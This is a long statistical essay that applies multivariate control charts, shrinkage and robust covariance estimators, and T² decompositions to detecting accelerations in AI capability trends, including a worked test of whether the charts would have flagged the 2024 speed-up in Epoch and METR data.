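A formula can choose the weight a to minimise the expected squared error in the matrix. With 12 quarters of data and a true correlation of 0.6, the best weight is about 0.09 for a target correlation of zero and 0.79 for a target of 0.5, so a target close to the true correlation should get most of the weight. In practice the observer must estimate the weight from the same 12 quarters, so it may be better to fix it in advance and try a few values.

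Several simulation studies support shrinkage for short baselines. In *Shrinkage estimates of covariance matrices*, Adegoke, Smith and colleagues (2018) proposed it for MCUSUM charts of individual observations with a small baseline. In *Multivariate control charts for monitoring process mean vector*, Omolofe, Adegoke and colleagues (2021) found that T² charts with several kinds of shrinkage outperformed those with the classical estimates. The doctoral thesis *Contributions to improve the power, efficiency and scope of control-chart methods* (2019) reports that shrinkage improved run lengths for both MCUSUM and MEWMA charts. In a later comparison of covariance estimators for MEWMA charts with small baselines, the shrinkage estimate gave the best run lengths. It also led to earlier detection in applications to bimetal thermostats and gene expression.

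Oyegoke, Adekeye and colleagues, in *Hotelling T2 control chart based on minimum vector variance*, give detailed run lengths for T² charts with 2 to 25 series. With 25 series and a baseline of 50 observations, the classical chart took an average of 17.8 observations to detect a shift of size 2, and the better of two shrinkage charts took 8.8. But some results are erratic. With two series, the classical chart's delay for a shift of size 1 fell from 97 observations to 52 as the baseline grew from 50 to 150, then rose to 96 at a baseline of 250. A longer baseline should not slow detection this much, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even the study's shortest baseline is about four times as long as 12 quarters.

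Shrinkage can be applied to the means too. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, moving the five estimated means towards a chosen point cut the MC1 chart's delay from 35 observations to 23. But the true means were very close to that point, and they warn that a randomly chosen point may bring no significant improvement. An observer of AI would need a good guess at the true trend lines, which are in dispute.

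### Why a shrunken matrix needs a new limit

The F limit of 34.6 depends on the exact distribution of the ordinary estimate, S. Shrinkage makes T² smaller and less variable, so a chart that kept this limit would hardly ever signal. The chi-squared limit of 12.84 is also wrong, because shrinkage doesn't remove all of the estimation error. The observer has to set the limit by repeating the simulation with S* in place of S, using the same target and the same rule for choosing a.

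T² with a fixed target no longer stays the same under linear transformations, so its distribution depends on the true correlations. The observer therefore cannot simulate it with independent random numbers and needs a realistic correlation, which is unknown. A cautious solution is to run the simulation at correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 and keep the highest of the three limits.

The limits that Cabana and Lillo published need some care because their method shrinks towards a matrix with no correlations and they simulated only uncorrelated data. They describe the estimator as approximately unaffected by linear transformations, but the approximation may not be accurate enough for three highly correlated series and a short baseline.

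### Estimating scatter from successive differences

All the methods so far assume that the baseline itself was stable. If one of the series jumped halfway through, the ordinary estimate counts the jump as scatter. An alternative uses only the change from each quarter to the next:

S_D = Σ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)′ / (2(m − 1))

The 2 is there because the difference between two independent values has twice the variance of one value. A jump affects only one difference. Suppose a series without a trend has a true variance of 1 and jumps by three standard deviations after the sixth of 12 quarters. The ordinary estimate then averages 3.5, while the estimate from differences averages 1.4.

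The difference matters most when the observer is checking the baseline for changes. Earlier research, described by Williams, Woodall and colleagues in *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T2 Statistic*, found that with the ordinary covariance matrix, a lasting jump near the middle of the baseline lowered the probability of an alarm below the false alarm rate, and larger jumps lowered it further. With successive differences, larger jumps were more likely to cause an alarm. Successive differences also work for gradual shifts.

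With 12 quarters, the estimate is considerably less precise, with the equivalent of about 7.6 degrees of freedom instead of 11. This would raise the limit for a new quarter without a trend from 34.6 to above 60. The limit for testing a quarter within the baseline depends on the quarter's position. The largest possible T² is 77 at either end and 22 in the middle, compared with 10.1 everywhere for the ordinary matrix. Williams and colleagues give formulas for these limits, but fitted them to baselines of 20 to 70 observations, so an observer with 12 has to simulate them.

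A trend inflates the covariance estimate unless the observer removes it first. The ECI's record scores rise by 3.5 points a quarter, about three times their scatter around the trend line, which would add 4.5 times the true variance to the estimate. Subtracting the average successive difference from each difference removes a straight-line trend. Williams and colleagues advise against an estimator that does this because it is biased even when the process is stable. But the bias is only a factor of m/(m − 1), or 12/11 here, and is easy to correct, so the estimator seems suitable for series with a trend.

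Autocorrelation is a more serious problem. When neighbouring quarters resemble each other, their differences are small, and the estimated variance averages 1 − φ times the true variance. If φ is 0.5, the estimate is half the true variance and T² doubles. The limit of 12.84 would then give a false alarm rate of about 9%, even with a very long baseline. The ordinary estimate is less biased, averaging 73% of the true variance with 12 quarters and a fitted trend, and it improves as the baseline grows.

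Successive differences are therefore mainly useful for checking the baseline. If they give a much smaller variance than the ordinary estimate, the baseline may contain a jump or a bend, or its quarterly values may be autocorrelated, but twelve quarters of data are seldom enough to tell which.

### Estimators that resist outliers

A single extreme quarter affects two successive differences, so the previous method offers no protection against it, but robust estimators do. The best known, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the most tightly clustered subset of quarters and calculates the means and covariances from those alone. For 12 quarters and three series, the usual subset has eight quarters, and a computer can check all 495 possible subsets almost instantly. Up to four bad quarters, however extreme, cannot make this estimate meaningless, whereas a single one can ruin the ordinary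 estimate.

The covariance matrix of the tightest eight quarters understates the normal scatter, so the method multiplies it by a correction factor. The method also wastes data if the baseline has no outliers. To recover some of that data, the observer can reweight by measuring every quarter's distance with the robust matrix, discarding only the quarters beyond a threshold, and recalculating from the rest. This is safer than repeatedly removing the quarter with the highest ordinary T², because several outliers can inflate the ordinary matrix so much that none of them stands out.

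This protection raises the control limit. Cabana and Lillo's estimator starts from medians, applies shrinkage and then reweights. For three series, a baseline of 20 observations and a false alarm rate of 1%, their fitted formula gives a limit of about 46, compared with an exact limit of 18 for the ordinary covariance matrix. They did not simulate baselines shorter than 20, but extending the formula to 12 would give a limit of 74, compared with 28 for the ordinary matrix. Variyath and Vattathoor's simulations, which set limits for checking the baseline, start at 30 observations.

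Trends and autocorrelation can also mislead a robust estimator. If the observer hasn't removed the trend, the tightest eight quarters will probably be consecutive. If the trend changed three quarters before the end of the baseline, the method may discard the three newest quarters as outliers and accurately describe the process before the change. A factory would usually want that, since a disturbance there is a fault to remove, but an observer of AI would lose the quarters that best describe current progress.

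With only 12 quarters, it is more practical to use the robust distances to choose which quarters to investigate. If an unusual quarter has a missing time horizon or a revised benchmark score, the observer can correct the data and go back to the ordinary or shrunken estimate.

### Self-starting charts

Estimates from a fixed baseline of 12 quarters don't improve as the chart runs. Self-starting charts avoid this by adding each new quarter to the baseline after testing it. *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* (2020) reviews several such charts and notes that good estimates often require a large baseline, which is the difficulty that motivates these charts.

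PRIMER-e describes a simple version for T². At time t, the observer calculates the means and covariance matrix from the t − 1 earlier observations and applies the F limit for a baseline of that length. With three series, the chart can start at the sixth quarter, but at a false alarm rate of 0.5% the limit is then over 1,400. It falls to 34.6 at the thirteenth quarter, 21.7 at the twenty-first and 16.3 at the forty-first. These limits assume that the series have no trend.

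Charts with memory need more care, because T² values with different limits cannot simply be added together. Sullivan and Jones designed a self-starting chart for individual multivariate observations, and Hawkins and Maboudou-Tchao later developed one for MEWMA. The second method converts each new observation into a set of scores that are exactly standard normal and independent while the process is in control. For AI series, the conversion would work like this:

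1. Fit the three trend lines to all earlier quarters, predict the new quarter, and divide each forecast error by √(1 + h) to allow for the error in the line.
2. Divide the benchmark's error by its estimated standard deviation, which gives a value with a t distribution.
3. Predict the horizon's error from the benchmark's, using the relationship in earlier quarters, and standardise what is left. Then do the same for compute, using both of the other series.
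4. Replace each value with the standard normal value that has the same tail probability.

The observer can then smooth the scores and use the limit for known parameters, such as 10.78 for λ = 0.1. This keeps a fixed error in the baseline mean from building up in a chart with memory, but only if the quarters are independent and normally distributed, because the conversion assumes both.

A self-starting chart also needs time to establish a baseline. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) examines how detection depends on how long the process runs in control before it changes. If AI progress accelerates in the seventh quarter of monitoring, the chart has only six earlier quarters for comparison, and data from the new trend will soon make up most of its baseline.

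Slow changes are the most dangerous because they become part of the chart's baseline. Suppose a series is in control for 12 quarters and then drifts from its old trend by 0.25 standard deviations per quarter. The table compares the average residual from the fixed line with the average forecast error when the observer refits the line every quarter.

| Quarters since the change | Residual from the fixed line | Forecast error from the refitted line |
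|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.75 |

The forecast error never exceeds 0.8 standard deviations. After about ten quarters it starts to shrink, because the line adjusts to the new slope. A CUSUM could still detect an error of this size if all three series shared it, but T² probably would not. If nobody notices the change in the first few years, the evidence gradually disappears from the chart.

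The observer can keep the original trend line, so that a change of slope continues to show, and update only the covariance matrix, using successive differences of the new residuals. A drift of 0.25 standard deviations per quarter adds just 3% to a variance estimated this way. The matrix becomes more accurate each year, although autocorrelation still makes it too small. The limit must still allow for the fixed line's error, which grows over time.

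## Finding which series caused an alarm

With a known covariance matrix, residuals of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) give a T² of 15.34 and raise an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which series is responsible, because T² is a single number and five other patterns of signs produce the same value. The three separate charts don't show it either, since all three residuals are the same size and well within their limits. In *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009) rate finding the problem as the most challenging of Jackson's four conditions for a multivariate procedure.

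### Why the largest residual can mislead

With two series, we can reasonably suspect the one with the larger standardised residual. Removing it always lowers T² the most, because T² then equals the square of the smaller residual. With three series, removing the one with the largest standardised residual may not lower T² the most.

Suppose the residuals are 2.0 for the benchmark index, 2.2 for the time horizon and −0.8 for compute, which gives a T² of 15.8. When the benchmark index and the horizon are this high, the baseline correlations predict that compute will be about 1.6 above trend, so compute is 2.4 below its predicted value. The horizon has the largest residual, but it is only 1.75 above the value predicted from the other two series. Compute is therefore the most out of line with the other series, even though its own chart would show the smallest deviation of the three.

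*Multivariate Control Charts* shows a cruder version of the same mistake. Its bar chart shows how far, in percent, each of five drug impurities was from its mean in an observation that raised an alarm. Two impurities stand out, but the textbook warns that the bars ignore the variances and covariances.

### The Mason, Tracy and Young decomposition

Mason, Tracy and Young (1995), in *Decomposition of T² for Multivariate Control Chart Interpretation*, split T² into independent parts. The observer puts the series in some order. The first term is the squared standardised residual of the first series on its own, which is called the unconditional term. Each later term is conditional. It takes the gap between a series' residual and the value predicted from the series before it, squares that gap and divides by the gap's usual variance. For three series,

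T² = T²₁ + T²₂.₁ + T²₃.₁,₂

where the numbers after the dot show which series supply the prediction. In the order benchmark, horizon, compute, the alarm splits as follows:

| Term | Residual | Predicted value | Gap | Variance of gap | Contribution to T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark alone | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Horizon, given benchmark | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Compute, given both | −1.5 | 1.125 | −2.625 | 0.55 | 12.53 |

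The predictions are ordinary regressions, and *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T² Control Chart Signals* (1997) uses this link to interpret alarms. The horizon's predicted value is 0.6 times the benchmark residual, and compute's is 0.375 times the sum of the other two residuals. Compute is 2.6 of its own standard deviations below its prediction. On the same scale, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.74, so the gap is 3.5 of its own standard deviations. With a known covariance matrix and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, each term has a limit of 7.88, and only the compute term exceeds it.

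### Different orders give different answers

If the observer takes compute first, then the benchmark, then the horizon, the terms are 2.25, 9.00 and 4.09. The total is still 15.34, but the benchmark now has the largest term because it is far above the value predicted from compute alone.

Bersimis and colleagues call this dependence on the order the method's main drawback. There are p! possible orders for p series, which is six for three series and 3.6 million for ten. Many terms repeat across orders, leaving 12 different terms for three series and 5,120 for ten, which is still a lot to check.

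Mason, Tracy and Young later published a scheme that stops early. The observer first checks the unconditional terms, sets aside any series that exceeds its limit, and recalculates T² for the rest. If that T² is still too high, they check each remaining series given one other, then given two others, and so on. In the running example, no unconditional term exceeds the limit of 7.88. When each series is checked given one other, benchmark given compute and horizon given compute are both 9.00, while horizon given benchmark is 0.56. The search ends at this step, and both unusual pairs include compute.

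*Multivariate Control Charts* describes a shortcut by Runger, Alt and Montgomery that leaves out one series at a time and records how much T² falls. Leaving out compute lowers it by 12.53, and leaving out either of the others lowers it by 4.09. Each drop equals the term that series would contribute if it were added last, after all the others. The drops don't add up to T², but the method needs only 11 calculations of T² for ten series.

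Step-down procedures by Wierda and by Timm also limit the search, by fixing the order of the series in advance. For AI, compute could reasonably go first, since companies need chips before they can train models. The alarm then means that compute was somewhat low, the benchmark was much higher than that compute would predict, and the horizon was also higher than the two together would predict.

The residuals can't show whether compute was low or the models were unexpectedly good. A fall of 2.6 standard deviations in compute alone would account for 12.53 of the 15.34, while a rise of 2.4 in both the benchmark and the horizon, with compute unchanged, would account for 13.09. The decomposition shows that the relationship between compute and the other two series has broken, but the observer needs outside evidence to tell whether compute or the other two moved.

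The search will also identify a series when the alarm is false. In the running example with a known matrix, every T² above 12.84 has at least one of its 12 terms above 7.88, so a large term is no evidence that the alarm was real.

### Regression-adjusted variables

Hawkins's method, mentioned earlier with CUSUM charts, also compares each series with its predicted value, but always predicts it from all the others. For the alarm, the adjusted residuals are 2.02 for the benchmark, 2.02 for the horizon and −3.54 for compute. Their squares are 4.09, 4.09 and 12.53, the same as in the leave-one-out shortcut.

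Hawkins's version keeps the sign of each deviation and doesn't require the variables to be put in order. In *Regression Adjustment for Variables in Multivariate Quality Control*, Hawkins (1993) considers it particularly effective when only one variable is likely to shift.

Adjusted residuals work less well for other changes. If compute alone falls by two standard deviations, its adjusted residual falls by 2.7, but the other two rise by 1.0 each because their predictions have dropped. If all three series rise by two standard deviations, each adjusted residual rises by only 0.67, since each series is roughly where the others predict. When all three unadjusted residuals are 3.2, T² is 13.96, but leaving out any one series lowers it by only 1.16. The Mason, Tracy and Young decomposition shows this change, but it attributes most of T² to whichever series comes first, with terms of 10.24, 2.56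 and 1.16.

Hawkins also showed that T² is a sum with one part per series. Each part is the series' residual times its gap from the predicted value, divided by the gap's variance. In the running example, the parts are 4.09, 4.09 and 7.16. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) uses parts of this form for more complicated data and gives each its own control limit, taken from its in-control distribution. In the running example, that limit would be about 9.1 at a rate of 0.5%, so no series would be flagged. An observer should choose the method before the alarm, because someone with several to choose from can easily find one that attributes the alarm to the series they expected.

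### Common movement and disagreement

For AI trends, I think the most useful first step is to check whether the series moved together or apart before trying to identify which one caused the alarm. The formula for equally correlated series splits this alarm into a common part of 0.34 and a disagreement part of 15.0, regardless of the order of the series. With a known covariance matrix and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for each part, the limits are 7.88 for the common part and 10.60 for the disagreement part, so the series clearly moved apart.

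This is a special case of a split by principal components, which the statistics program JMP offers as an option (JMP, *T Square Partitioned*, 2025). When all correlations are equal, the first component is the average of the series. In the running example it accounts for 73% of the total variance. JMP's manual suggests that a chart of only the largest components may be more sensitive when there are many correlated series. In this example, a chart of only the first component would show 0.34 and miss the alarm.

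Bersimis and colleagues warn that principal components don't always have a physical meaning. The first component in the example does, because it is the average of the three series, but it would give compute less weight if compute were less correlated with the other two. The remaining two components have equal variances, so their directions are arbitrary and the observer should keep them together as one disagreement part.

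| Part that is large | Pattern | What it may mean for AI | Less interesting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | All above trend | General acceleration | Baseline lines too low or too shallow |
| Common | All below trend | General slowdown | Lines too steep, or few releases that quarter |
| Disagreement | Models up, compute down | More ability from the same computing power | Models trained on chips sold earlier |
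| Disagreement | Models down, compute up | Companies use more chips to serve users, or get less from training | New chips not yet used for training |
| Disagreement | Benchmark up, horizon down | Progress on tests that doesn't extend to long tasks | Missing horizon, or a task suite that is too easy |

Some alarms fit neither kind. For example, a common part of 6 and a disagreement part of 8 are each below their own limits, but they add up to a T² of 14, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Disagreement is the larger part in about 71% of false alarms because it covers two of the three directions in which noise can move the point. A disagreement alarm therefore needs at least as much checking as an acceleration alarm.

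### Dating a change after a CUSUM or MEWMA alarm

An alarm from a chart with memory may come several quarters after the change, so the observer has to estimate the date of the change before asking which series moved. A CUSUM gives a rough date, the quarter after it was last at zero. Pignatiello and Samuel (2001), in *Estimation of the Change Point of a Normal Process Mean in SPC Applications*, concluded that the maximum likelihood estimate is better than the dates built into CUSUM and EWMA charts. Kapase and Ghute credit Nedumaran and colleagues with a version of that estimate for several series in 2000.

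For each possible starting quarter, the observer averages the residuals from then until now, calculates the T² of that average, and multiplies by the number of quarters averaged. The likeliest date has the highest score. The six quarters used to illustrate the CUSUM, in which the aimed chart signalled in the sixth, give these scores:

| Assumed first quarter of the change | Average benchmark, horizon, compute since then | Score |
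|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.87 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 0.90, 1.02, 0.82 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 1.23, 1.15, 1.23 | 7.89 |
| 4 | 1.00, 1.13, 0.97 | 4.49 |
| 5 | 1.10, 0.95, 1.25 | 3.53 |
| 6 | 0.90, 1.60, 1.40 | 2.95 |

The third quarter has the highest score, which matches the CUSUM's date, but the shift began in the first quarter and a poor second quarter hid it. The first quarter's score is only 0.56 lower. Pignatiello and Samuel also use the likelihood to find a range of plausible dates. A common rule of thumb is to keep every date that scores within about 4 of the highest, which here includes the first through fourth quarters.

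To find which series moved, the observer splits the highest score, 7.89, in the same way as T². The common part is 7.85 and the disagreement part is 0.04, so the three series rose together. The score for the first quarter leads to the same conclusion. If the observer expects a steeper trend rather than a jump, they should replace the average with a line starting at each possible date.

For a MEWMA chart, the smoothed column can be decomposed directly. In the sixth quarter it is (0.47, 0.47, 0.43), and the terms of its charted value are 4.1, 1.1 and 0.2 in the usual order. The first term is large only because the benchmark comes first. The smoothed values also give weight to quarters before the change, so the averages in the table are a better guide to the size of the shift.

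With many series, the observer can compare each one's mean before and after the estimated date of the change. *A Change-Point Based Control Chart for Detecting Sparse Changes* (2021) tested this on 100 simulated series over windows of 40 observations, a much longer history than AI has. Even for the larger shifts, the comparison correctly identified only about 80% of the series that had changed.

### Checks before believing an alarm

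**A revised measurement.** The observer should download every series again and repeat the calculation, since a small correction can cancel an alarm. In the running example, T² would fall below 12.84 if compute were 0.3 standard deviations higher or the benchmark residual were 0.6 standard deviations lower. That drop in the residual is about two-thirds of a point on the ECI if its residuals have a standard deviation of 1.16 points. It also helps to calculate how large a correction would cancel the alarm and check whether the source has made corrections of that size before.

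A single release can set both the benchmark record and the longest horizon. If removing that model lowered their residuals from 1.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, T² would fall to 6.8 and there would be no alarm. A series of records is supposed to follow the best model, so depending on one release doesn't make the alarm false. But the two high residuals come from one event and may share its measurement errors. A comparable result from another developer would make a change of trend much more convincing.

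A disagreement alarm can occur when the series become less closely correlated while all their trends continue as before. *Monitoring Covariance in Multichannel Profiles via Functional Graphical Models* (2026) tests each pair of series separately to find the relationship responsible, with a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* describes a method that finds the largest set of parameters showing no evidence of change and treats the rest as changed.

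Both need more data than an observer of AI will have soon after an alarm. If a correlation fell from a known 0.6 to zero, the observer would need about 11 quarters of data for an even chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level. JMP (2026) can test for a change in the means, the covariance matrix or both, but estimating a separate matrix for three series takes at least four quarters on each side of the change. Until then, the observer can check the signs of later residuals instead.

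Every conditional term depends on predictions from the baseline, and 12 quarters of data give a badly estimated covariance matrix and therefore poor predictions. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis describe a chemical process with three variables whose correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. Two graphical methods attributed an alarm to the third variable, but that baseline had 100 observations.

For the running example, the observer can repeat the decomposition with other plausible correlations:

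| Correlation of every pair | Benchmark alone | Horizon, given benchmark | Compute, given both | T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 1.21 | 5.58 | 9.04 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 12.53 | 15.34 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 27.79 | 30.29 |

Leaving out compute lowers T² the most in every row, and would do so for any set of positive correlations, even though the size of the compute term varies fivefold. The earlier alarm at (2.0, 2.2, −0.8) is more sensitive to the correlations. If they were 0.3, its T² would be only 10.4, and removing the horizon would lower it the most.

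The limits for the terms must also allow for estimation error. With a known matrix, an in-control process would produce a compute term of 12.53 or more about once in 2,500 quarters. If the correlations of 0.6 were estimated from 12 quarters with fitted trend lines, a term that large would occur about once in 25 quarters. There would also be no overall alarm, because the T² limit would be about 50. An observer with such an alarm from a real baseline can leave out each of the 12 quarters in turn and repeat the decomposition. If leaving out a quarter changes which series is identified as the cause, it is safer to report only that the series have diverged.

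## Would a joint chart have caught the 2024 acceleration?

The 2024 acceleration is the best documented change in an AI trend, so it makes a good test. At the usual false alarm rate of 0.5%, a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index alone would have raised an alarm in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1. A joint chart of the index and METR's time horizon would still not have raised one by August 2025, because five records before the change are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix.

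Nobody could have run either chart in 2024, because both use scores calculated later. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and Epoch AI built its index after that.

### How Epoch AI found the break

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the 17 models that had set a record on the index, using data up to December 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. The date is uncertain. When Epoch resampled the records, the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, with a break in October 2024.

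Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* used a similar fit as a detector, which flags an acceleration if the slope after the break is at least twice the slope before it. On the historical data, the break again came in April 2024, but the ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold, so the detector did not flag the speed-up it might have been expected to find.

Epoch also tested the detector on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When nothing had changed, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Epoch calls the method ad hoc and suggests borrowing from the literature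 on sequential testing, which includes control charts.

The detector's threshold applies to the size of the change, however precisely the two slopes are estimated. Two noisy slopes can easily differ by a factor of two by chance and trigger the detector, while a real acceleration of 1.95 times would never count, however much data confirmed it. A control chart would avoid both problems because its limit depends on the noise.

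Neither of these analyses shows that a sharp break describes the data better than a smooth curve. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors in predicting the next six months, added one observation and repeated the process. It did this for four metrics:

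| Metric | Sped up? |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | Yes |
| An index built from several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| An index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | No |

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described the three metrics that sped up. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves also did well on individual metrics, so the comparison is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up at a particular moment.

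WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. However, Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so they are weaker evidence of a general acceleration than three unrelated metrics would be.

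The separate lines may also explain why the break seems to come before the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024. On that date, Epoch's line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above its line for other models. If two segments have to meet, the steeper one must start early to reach the higher level. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024, so a sudden jump in September could look like a change of slope in spring.

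### Five records and o1-mini

All these analyses use data from after the change, but an observer in September 2024 would have had only the earlier records. Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists five records starting with GPT-4 and ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch considers GPT-4 the first truly frontier model in the data. A least-squares line through the five records rises by 2.3 points a year.

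| Model | Release | Score | Residual from the five-record line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.19 | +0.42 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.51 | −1.47 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.61 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.80 | +0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.00 | +1.32 |
| **o1-mini** (new) | September 2024 | 136.64 | +7.43 |

The five baseline residuals have a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so o1-mini's score is six standard deviations above the line. If the line and the standard deviation were exactly right, noise would produce a residual this large about twice in a billion records.

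But five records are too few to estimate either of them well. The standard error of the forecast, including the usual allowance for extending a fitted line, is 1.54 points, which gives a t value of 4.83. With three degrees of freedom, an in-control process would produce a value at least that far from zero with a probability of 0.017, or about once in 59 records. The chart would raise an alarm at a false alarm rate of 2.5% but not at 0.5%, where the limit is 7.45. Someone who had decided beforehand to watch only for rises could halve the probability to 0.008, which is still above 0.5%.

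The baseline is also poor. The last four residuals climb steadily, and those four records alone rise by 11.5 points a year. If progress had already sped up in the spring, the baseline includes part of the change, which makes its slope and scatter too large. GPT-4's 2023 score almost alone determines the left end of the line, so the slope depends heavily on it.

### Adding the time horizon and compute

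An observer might hope that a second series would strengthen the evidence. With so short a baseline, it mainly raises the limit. These are the exact limits for T² after allowing for the error in the fitted lines:

| Series on the chart | Limit at 5% | Limit at 2.5% | Limit at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 55.6 |
| 2 | 57 | 117 | 597 |
| 3 | 1,941 | 7,777 | about 194,500 |
| 4 | none | none | none |

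The T² of o1-mini on the index alone is 4.83 squared, or 23.3. With three series, even the loosest of these limits requires a departure of 44 estimated standard errors in some direction, and with four series the covariance matrix has no inverse.

The time horizon can serve as the second series, since Epoch's earlier data include METR's original estimates. These data have no horizon for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o or for o1-mini. The November version of GPT-4o stands in for the first, and o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini, stands in for the second. The 22-minute horizon of o1-preview is 0.87 doublings above the line fitted to the five earlier horizons, with a t value of only 1.1.

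Together, the two residuals give a T² of 77, which exceeds the 5% limit of 57 (p = 0.037). Adding the horizon therefore makes the evidence weaker than it was for the index alone. The result also depends on which model supplies the index residual. If o1-preview supplies it, as it does the horizon residual, instead of o1-mini, T² falls to 56 and the chart gives no alarm even at the 5% level.

Much of the T² value of 77 comes from an estimated correlation of 0.90 between the two series' residuals. That estimate has only three degrees of freedom, so it rules out little more than a strongly negative true correlation. With a correlation of 0.6 and the same variances, T² would be 28.

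The alarm would also have been misleading. Because the estimated correlation is so high, a large rise in the index with a modest rise in the horizon shows up on the chart as a disagreement between the series. Someone following the usual advice for that pattern would have suspected that the benchmarks had become easier, or that models had improved at tests but not at long tasks, although within a year it was clear that both series had sped up.

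Waiting for more records helps the single chart but not the joint one. This table keeps the five-record lines fixed and extends the test to August 2025. The horizon is the longest METR had measured for any model released by that date.

| Date of index record | Model | Points above the line | Longest horizon, minutes | T², index alone (limit 55.6) | T², index and horizon (limit 597) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
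| September 2024 | o1-mini | 7.4 | 22 | 23.3 | 77 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 12.9 | 39 | 56.4 | 190 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 56 | 53.3 | 174 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 16.5 | 91 | 69.5 | 206 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 18.7 | 137 | 68.3 | 203 |

The index alone passes its 0.5% limit with o1, drops just below it in March and passes it again in April. The joint T² levels off at around 200, a third of its limit. More time doesn't help because the departure from trend and the error from the baseline slope both grow in proportion to the time since the baseline. If the false alarm rate were 2.5%, the index alone would signal in September 2024 and the joint chart in December.

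Training compute would be a worse third series. Epoch's data contain no training compute figure for o1-preview or o1. Epoch also estimated several of the baseline figures, including those for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from benchmark scores, so a compute residual calculated from them would partly repeat the benchmark residual.

### The same test with other baselines

The single-series alarm depends on which edition of the index the observer uses and where the baseline starts.

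| Baseline | Slope, points per year | Standard deviation | o1-mini above the line | t value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five records, edition of September 2026 | 2.3 | 1.24 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 0.017 |
| Five records, earlier edition | 3.1 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| Nine records from December 2021, earlier edition | 8.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 | about 0.5 |

The probability differs sevenfold between the first two rows, mostly because the later edition corrects one model's release date. The earlier edition lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and dates it to May 2024, which makes it a record before o1-mini. The later edition lists two versions, one from May with a score of 127.2 and one from late September with a score of 132.7.

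The third row starts before GPT-4, when scores rose quickly from a low level. Compared with that longer history, o1-mini does not stand out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* similarly found that a straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. It is hard to choose between the baselines on statistical grounds. The longer one has more data, but its slope mixes the fast progress of 2022 with the slower progress that followed, and Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

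Even with the baseline fixed, o1-mini's score is an estimate, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. If the score were 133.0 and the earlier scores were unchanged, the probability would be 0.09.

### Later claims of acceleration

More recent claims of acceleration also depend on what the observer measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research tasks. Its main measure is the ratio of the computing time an expert needs to reach a given score to the time a model needs. Among frontier models, this ratio doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). But the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so a chart of final scores from the same experiments would have shown no break.

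METR examined progress inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later growth look faster.

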